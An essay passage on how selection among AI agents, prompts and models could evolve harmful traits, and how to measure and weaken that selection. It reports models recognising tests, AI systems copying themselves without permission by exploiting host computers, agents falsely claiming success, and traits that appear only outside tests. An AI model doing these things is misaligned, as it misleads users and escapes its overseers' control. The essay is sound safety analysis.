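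Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that people will be able to judge AI only by its outward behaviour, which carries some risk, but points out that dog breeders worked this way for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Boudry and Friederich had already given a less reassuring example, in which breeders reactivated a dormant gene and produced poisonous potatoes. Potato breeders have some advantages over AI developers. A bad variety poisons a few people before anyone plants it widely, whereas a company can release a model to millions of users at once. Some language models can also recognise when they are being tested, which potatoes cannot do.

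The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that caution can also do harm, and cites the deaths from air pollution that nuclear power could have prevented. They are closer on policy, since both want to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

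### Danger without selfishness

Boudry argues that deception requires something with a stake in the outcome. A moth's false eyespots benefit the genes that produce them, whereas deceiving people has no effect on a deployed language model's future propagation. Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who writes that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". Drexler also observes that a single AI system may now consist of dozens of models that run briefly for particular tasks, with no lasting entity among them.

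Drexler's point gives good reason not to expect an agent to fear being switched off just because developers choose between versions. But it concerns the vehicle, and selection can still change what gets copied. If a company uses customer ratings to decide which prompt or set of weights to keep, and misleading answers get better ratings, then whether that prompt or those weights continue to be copied depends on misleading people. This is true even if the agent that gives the answer stops running a second later.

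The philosophers Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao make a related argument in their 2026 *Philosophy of Science* article, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. The arithmetic market illustrates how harm can evolve without selfishness, because its agents became cheap and useless without knowing that anyone was paying them. Pilgrim and colleagues say the result resembles the selfish behaviour Hendrycks describes, although no agent was pursuing its own interest. If harm doesn't require selfishness, much of the danger remains even if Boudry and Friederich are right that breeders can avoid selfishness.

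### A model with a mistaken breeder

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) provides a mathematical way to compare selection by an evaluator with selection by real outcomes. In each generation of its model, the environment is in one of two states, and every individual takes either action a or action b. Action a succeeds in one state, which occurs with probability p, and action b succeeds in the other. Individuals that choose the successful action have m offspring, and the others have none. All members of a lineage inherit the same probability, f, of choosing a.

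If a lineage always chose a, it would die out the first time b was the right choice. Its average growth, measured by the logarithm of its size, is

log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest when f = p. Lo and Zhao call the growth that a lineage loses by using any other f its growth regret:

R(f) = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Growth regret equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the environment's probabilities and the lineage's. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The regret is zero when the two distributions match (f = p), and doubling a small error roughly quadruples it.

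Lo and Zhao then suppose that p changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour, and the rest still use 0.4. They compare three modes of evolution:

- *Darwinian*: behaviour never changes within a lineage, so the population adapts only as the rare lineage spreads.
- *Lamarckian*: the other lineage also learns, closing 10% of its remaining gap in each generation, and its offspring inherit the improvement.
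- *Agent-directed*: before learning, the other lineage tries out one or more variants, each of which closes a random share of the gap, up to half. An evaluator keeps the best variant.

Their simulations give these average times:

| Mode | Generations to cut regret to 10% | To 1% | To 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 125 | 145 | 160 |
| Lamarckian | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
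| Agent-directed, ten variants | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

Most of the time in Darwinian evolution passes before the rare lineage becomes common. After that, regret falls at a long-run rate of 0.16 per generation, not much slower than the 0.21 under Lamarckian evolution. Agent-directed evolution with one variant reaches 0.82. If learning closed less than about 8% of the gap per generation, the Lamarckian long-run rate would be the lowest of the three, because learning makes the lineages more alike and leaves selection less to act on. Agent-directed evolution is this fast partly because every variant is assumed to move in the right direction.

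The model is most relevant to breeding when the evaluator has the wrong target. Lo and Zhao prove that the searching lineage then approaches the wrong behaviour as fast as it would the right one, and that trying more variants only gets it there sooner. The evaluator's measurements keep improving, but the lineage's true regret settles at a fixed level above zero.

Natural selection can eventually correct the population, because the rare lineage still has the right behaviour and leaves more offspring. This takes longer when the evaluator's mistake is smaller. If the evaluator's target is 0.55 when the best behaviour is 0.6, the searching lineage gets close to 0.55 within about six generations. The rare lineage then gains about 0.5% per generation on the searching lineage, and would take about 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. If the target were 0.3, the rare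 lineage would need about 48 generations.

This correction can happen only if the evaluator hasn't already eliminated the rare lineage. A developer who keeps only the highest scorers would discard it, since it scores badly against the mistaken target. In this model, foresight is the safeguard Boudry and Friederich take it to be only when the evaluator is right.

The theorem also does not show that open competition would correct AI in people's favour, because "real outcomes" in the model are numbers of offspring and the best behaviour is whatever makes a lineage grow fastest. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a companion paper, finds that natural selection can favour a mixture of behaviour that benefits humans and behaviour that serves the AI, when the mixture grows faster in the long run than either alone.

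### Prompt libraries, model releases and markets

Whether breeding counts as natural selection is a question about words, but the dispute also depends on three empirical questions: whether people control copying, whether ability and controllability are linked, and whether developers notice harmful traits before they spread. Evidence on the control of copying is changing quickly. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, or copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that hosted them. They acknowledge that this ability didn't evolve. An ecosystem would also need copies that persist, differ and compete over many rounds.

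In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) think the distinction between breeder and ecosystem will be hard to use until it can be measured. They propose checking a system for five properties: whether it can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist, whether it has ways to vary them, whether anything selects among the variants, and what access it has to the outside world. A system can have some of these properties without others, so many real cases fall between the two categories.

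A company's prompt library can change through what Darwin called unconscious selection, which he placed between deliberate breeding and natural selection. Employees copy prompts that worked for a colleague, change a few words and forget the other prompts. People make every copy, but nobody has a breeding goal for the library as a whole. This selection should favour prompts whose results look impressive at a glance. If software began saving and reusing prompts according to their success rate, people would still define success, but they might no longer read the prompts.

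Model releases are much closer to deliberate breeding than to open competition. A developer compares a few candidates over weeks or months, and choosing one out of 20 provides only about 4.3 bits of selection. Training and design therefore shape a new model far more than selection between candidates does, although selection can still favour one with a fault the tests don't cover. If the developer publishes the weights, it no longer controls copying, and other people's choices determine which modified versions spread.

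In a market, customers select the agents. They select well for things they can check, such as price and speed, but almost blindly for things they can't, such as whether an agent quietly skipped part of the work. A market could also become an ecosystem without any agent escaping. Companies might let purchasing agents decide which other agents to hire, and let software copy and modify the ones that win the most contracts. Each company would still own its agents and could switch them off, but no person would be choosing which designs continued.

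## How to detect selection and weaken it

Selection among versions of an agent can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a company runs 100 customer-support agents that differ only in their system prompts, and every month its engineers drop some prompts and edit copies of others. To find out whether selection is happening, they need to know what passes from one version to the next. Here it is the prompt, but it could also include saved memories or tools. They also need to know who or what decides which prompts continue, and whether different behavior by an agent would have changed that decision. The effect of behavior is obvious when prompts compete on a score. It is easier to miss when engineers keep the prompts that nobody complained about, or when a script deletes any agent that goes over budget.

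### Measuring selection from a family tree

The engineers then need a log that records each new version's parent, the changes, and the reason for copying that parent. The log has to keep versions that left no copies, because a calculation that includes only successful agents can't show what distinguished them. Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agent systems to keep such records for prompts, memories, tool libraries, add-on weights, merged models, reward models and deployment settings. Imitation counts as copying too. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026), which measures selection in a simulated society, counts an imitator as a descendant of the agent it imitates. By that rule, a prompt with a paragraph pasted from another prompt has two parents.

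The engineers can use the log to calculate the covariance between a trait and the number of copies an agent leaves. Suppose four agents falsely claim to have solved a customer's problem in 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% of cases, and leave 0, 1, 1 and 2 copies respectively. The averages are 15% for false claims and 1 for copies. Each agent's rate multiplied by its number of copies averages 22.5%, so the covariance is 22.5 − 15 × 1 = 7.5 percentage points. If the copies behave like their parents, selection raises the rate of false claims from 15% to 22.5% in one round. If the new agents instead make false claims 25% of the time, the other 2.5 points came from the rewriting.

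Four agents are too few to rule out luck. Assigning the same numbers of copies at random would produce a covariance this large one time in twelve. Adding agents helps less than one might expect, because related agents behave alike. In the arithmetic market, Pilgrim and colleagues therefore treated each run of 20 agents as a single data point, which left them with ten data points per condition.

### Random survivors as a control

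A neutral control, like the one in the arithmetic market, picks both the parents and the agents to remove at random. For a fair comparison, it needs the same founders, tasks, rewriting procedure and rate of replacement as the population under selection. Pilgrim and colleagues also reused their random seeds, so the neutral runs used the same arithmetic problems as the markets.

The neutral control runs replaced agents at almost exactly the same rate as the token market, but 2.7 times as often as the accuracy market. If rewriting agents tends to make them more accurate, the control may overstate how far accuracy would have risen in the accuracy market without selection.

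A neutral control costs about as much to run as the population it is compared with. Serving real customers with randomly chosen agents would also be unwise, so a company would probably have to run the control on old or simulated support tickets.

### Evolutionary activity

Artificial life researchers have an established method that needs no measurements of behaviour. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) count the time steps in which each genotype (distinct genetic design) exists, and call this count the genotype's activity. Diversity is the number of genotypes present, and mean activity is their total activity divided by diversity.

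Useful designs should last longer than useless ones, but some useless designs last by luck. To account for this, Bedau and colleagues run a "neutral shadow" beside the real population. Shadow creatures have genotypes but don't eat, move or fight. Whenever a creature is born in the real population, a randomly chosen shadow creature reproduces with the same mutation rate, and whenever a real creature dies, a random shadow creature dies too.

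Here is what the counters might show after ten rounds:

| | Rounds each design has existed | Diversity | Total activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real population | 10, 9, 7, 2 | 4 | 28 | 7 |
| Neutral shadow | 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 20 | 2.5 |

Bedau and colleagues subtract the shadow's mean activity from the real mean activity, which leaves 4.5 rounds. Rechtsteiner and Bedau, in *A Generic Neutral Model for Measuring Excess Evolutionary Activity of Genotypes*, also divide the difference by the shadow's mean activity. Here that gives 4.5/2.5 = 1.8, so the real designs have lasted 2.8 times as long as expected if survival were random. Rechtsteiner and Bedau also offer a simpler control for people who can't build a shadow. Each step copies r random individuals with mutations and removes r random individuals, which keeps the population size fixed. In their test, this gave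 results very close to the shadow's.

The shadow also helps set the threshold above which a design's activity counts as evidence that the design is useful. Studies of Ecolab, a simulated ecosystem, had used an arbitrary threshold of 10. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* found that the real and shadow populations were nearly the same at activity levels between 10 and 50, and that only activity above 50 was very likely to reflect adaptation.

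These statistics depend on what the observer counts. Bedau and colleagues applied them to Echo, a world whose agents fight, trade and mate without a written fitness function. When nearly every child had a mutation, Echo looked the same as its shadow, because no genotype spread far enough to show an advantage. Language models that rewrite prompts create the same problem, since almost every new prompt is unique. In the arithmetic market, counting whole prompts could miss most of the selection. Measuring how long an instruction such as "don't show your working" persists would probably reveal it.

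How a measure is corrected can matter as much as what it counts. *Flow-Lenia* (2025) compared several versions of a simulated world in which patterns of matter evolve. Dividing activity by the total amount of matter reversed the ranking of the versions.

A shadow also becomes less relevant as the real population evolves away from it. In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, Channon reports that a world called Geb was the first artificial system to pass Bedau and colleagues' test for unbounded evolution, but criticises the test for letting the shadow diverge in this way. Channon's solution is to reset the shadow regularly to match the real population. A design gains a point if it survives until the next reset in the real population but not in the shadow, and loses one if it survives only in the shadow.

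Activity measures how much of a design's persistence comes from selection. Rechtsteiner and Bedau point out that it has no particular correlation with fitness. High activity does not mean that a design is good, because an exploit can persist just as long as a legitimate solution.

### Ways to weaken the pressure

The simplest way to limit selection is to run fewer generations, since each round can add only a limited amount. If 1% of agents have an exploit that gives them 20% more copies than other agents each round, about 6% will have it after ten rounds and about 94% after forty. Stopping after ten rounds also means losing the other improvements that the next thirty would have produced.

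Culling fewer agents weakens each round of selection. If scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth of agents average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the top half about 0.8. For a trait that rises steadily with the score, keeping half the agents instead of a tenth therefore cuts the selection pressure by slightly more than half. But the developer then has to keep many mediocre agents.

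A lottery for some of the places also reduces the pressure. Suppose half of 100 agents have some trait, and there are 20 places for survivors, each of which produces five copies. On merit, agents with the trait win 16 places. They average 1.6 copies each and the others 0.4, so the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.6 − 0.4) = 0.30. A lottery open to everyone gives each agent one copy on average, so its expected covariance with any trait is zero. If merit and the lottery each fill half the places, an agent's expected fitness w is the average of its fitness on merit, m, and its fitness in the lottery, l:

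Cov(w, z) = ½Cov(m, z) + ½Cov(l, z) = ½Cov(m, z)

Agents with the trait now average 1.3 copies and the others 0.7, so the covariance is 0.15, half its previous value. This assumes that the odds for each merit place stay the same. If the ten merit places instead go to the ten highest scorers, and nine of them have the trait, the covariance falls only to 0.20.

Deciding half the places by lottery halves the covariance, which mostly delays the trait's spread. The trait that took 12 generations to spread from 10% of agents to half would take about 24. But a lottery can stop a trait from spreading if copying is unreliable. At a 10% share, that trait stopped spreading when 15% of its carriers' children lacked it, and with half the places decided by lottery, about 8% would be enough.

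The lottery weakens selection for good work as much as selection for exploits, and studies disagree about how much this matters. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tested a method in which a language model writes a batch of programs, then writes more after seeing a random subset of those that ran. Simple methods of this kind competed well with systems that choose parents by score. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), however, found that favouring high-scoring parents beat random search on every task. Too much randomness can also make a population lose the adaptations it gained through selection. This happened in two of 20 runs of Geb, after the population collapsed to about the minimum of 20 agents that Channon had set and survival became effectively random.

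Restarting from an early ancestor removes everything its descendants evolved, good and bad. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* (Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski, 2015) notes that researchers can save and restore whole populations in Avida, so they can restart exactly there. A parentage log helps the developer pick an ancestor older than the exploit. But a language model that has written an exploit may write it again after the restart. A developer who keeps restarting until a run turns out well is also selecting among runs.

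A developer could also choose survivors on evidence that the agents' behaviour cannot influence. An agent's lineage then gains nothing if the agent fools the people who choose, but selection may still act on behaviour. For example, an agent can't change the length of its own prompt, but if short prompts make agents curt, a developer who keeps the agents with the shortest prompts also selects for curtness. Only a random draw makes the expected covariance with survival zero for every trait, and then any improvement has to come from deliberate edits. As a compromise, a developer could drop agents that fail a fixed minimum standard and choose among the rest by lottery. Agents could still evolve to cheat on the standard, but they would gain nothing by exceeding it.

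Some other methods change what selection favours instead of weakening it. Context swapping gives the benefit of a learner's sacrifice to a rival, and selecting whole teams makes harming teammates less advantageous. Ofria's final fix in Avida measured replication in the organisms' own environment instead of in a separate test.

### What remains after selection stops

If survivors are chosen at random, the average of a trait is expected to shift only when copying changes the trait. Software can copy a design exactly, in which case an exploit found in 94% of agents when selection stops has an expected share of 94% a thousand generations later.

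Behaviour can long outlast its usefulness even in animals, which copy their genes imperfectly. Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey (2022), in *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours*, distinguish relaxed selection, in which a trait no longer helps, from reversed selection, in which it does harm. Some California ground squirrels have lived without predatory snakes for 70,000 to 300,000 years. They have lost much of their resistance to venom, but they still defend themselves against snakes and are wary of sticks that look like snakes. Rayner and colleagues suggest that behaviour may last longer than physical traits partly because a rarely used behaviour does little to reduce an animal's fitness. Similarly, if nobody gives a certain kind of test, an agent's habit of cheating on it would not hurt the agent's chances of being selected.

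In *What are the costs of learning?* (2019), Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues bred parasitic wasps for ten generations to learn quickly which colour signalled a host. After 22 more generations without selection, the wasps still scored 16.6 points higher, on a scale from −100 to 100, than control lines always bred from randomly chosen mothers. Lines that were selected once every six or seven generations scored 25 points higher. An occasional round of selection can therefore preserve much of what continuous selection produced.

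Some traits fade much sooner once selection stops. *Separating two tightly linked species-defining phenotypes in Bactrocera with hybrid recombinant analysis* reports that selection raised the share of male hybrid fruit flies that mated early in the day from 7% to 63% in one generation. After eight generations without deliberate selection, the share had fallen to 18%.

How long a trait lasts depends partly on what else uses the same genes. Ostrowski and colleagues started with Avida organisms that could perform several logic functions. They rewarded one function and either ignored or punished another, with 100 populations in each condition, for thousands of generations:

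| Ancestor | Rewarded function | Other function | Populations that lost the other function when it was ignored | When it was punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EQU | OR | 3 | 100 |
| 1 | OR | EQU | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | EQU | OR | 2 | 100 |
| 2 | OR | EQU | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | EQU | AND | 1 | 47 |
| 2 | AND | EQU | 100 | 100 |

The ancestors' code for OR and AND was part of their code for EQU. Organisms that needed EQU therefore usually kept the simpler functions, while those that needed only a simpler function always lost EQU. Even when AND was punished, fewer than half the populations lost it, because few mutations could remove it without damaging EQU. If an exploit relies on skills the agent also needs for its job, ending the reward for the exploit may do very little to remove it.

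A developer who wants to remove an evolved trait therefore usually has to restore an older design or select against the trait. Selecting against it can instead favour agents that show the trait only outside the test, as happened in Avida.

### Thresholds for evolvability

Rana and Singh want regulators to add an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing checks on AI systems. Regulators would check whether a system can become a lineage by looking for their five properties (new instances, inheritance, variation, selection and outside access). Permission to release the system would then depend on explicit thresholds. Agents would not be allowed to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. Developers would sign every variant and be able to revoke it. They would also run agents in isolated environments, keep independent logs of risky tool use, and test in advance whether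 agents still accept shutdown in unfamiliar conditions.

These are sensible precautions, but most are prohibitions or safeguards, and none is a measured level of evolvability. Rana and Singh give no numbers and don't say how many of the five properties a system must have, or to what degree, before the rules apply. If a company saves prompts, rewrites them, keeps those with the best ratings and gives its agents a web browser, its system already has four of the five. If the software also starts extra agents at busy times, it may have all five. By contrast, their main example is an agent that revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one long run. It has inheritance and variation, but without selection among copies, its changes are learning within one agent's life rather than evolution.

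The covariance between a trait and how often an agent is copied, compared with a neutral control, could measure the selection property. A regulator would still have to specify which traits matter and over how many generations, because strong selection for politeness may be harmless, while weak selection for misleading users can transform a population if it lasts long enough.
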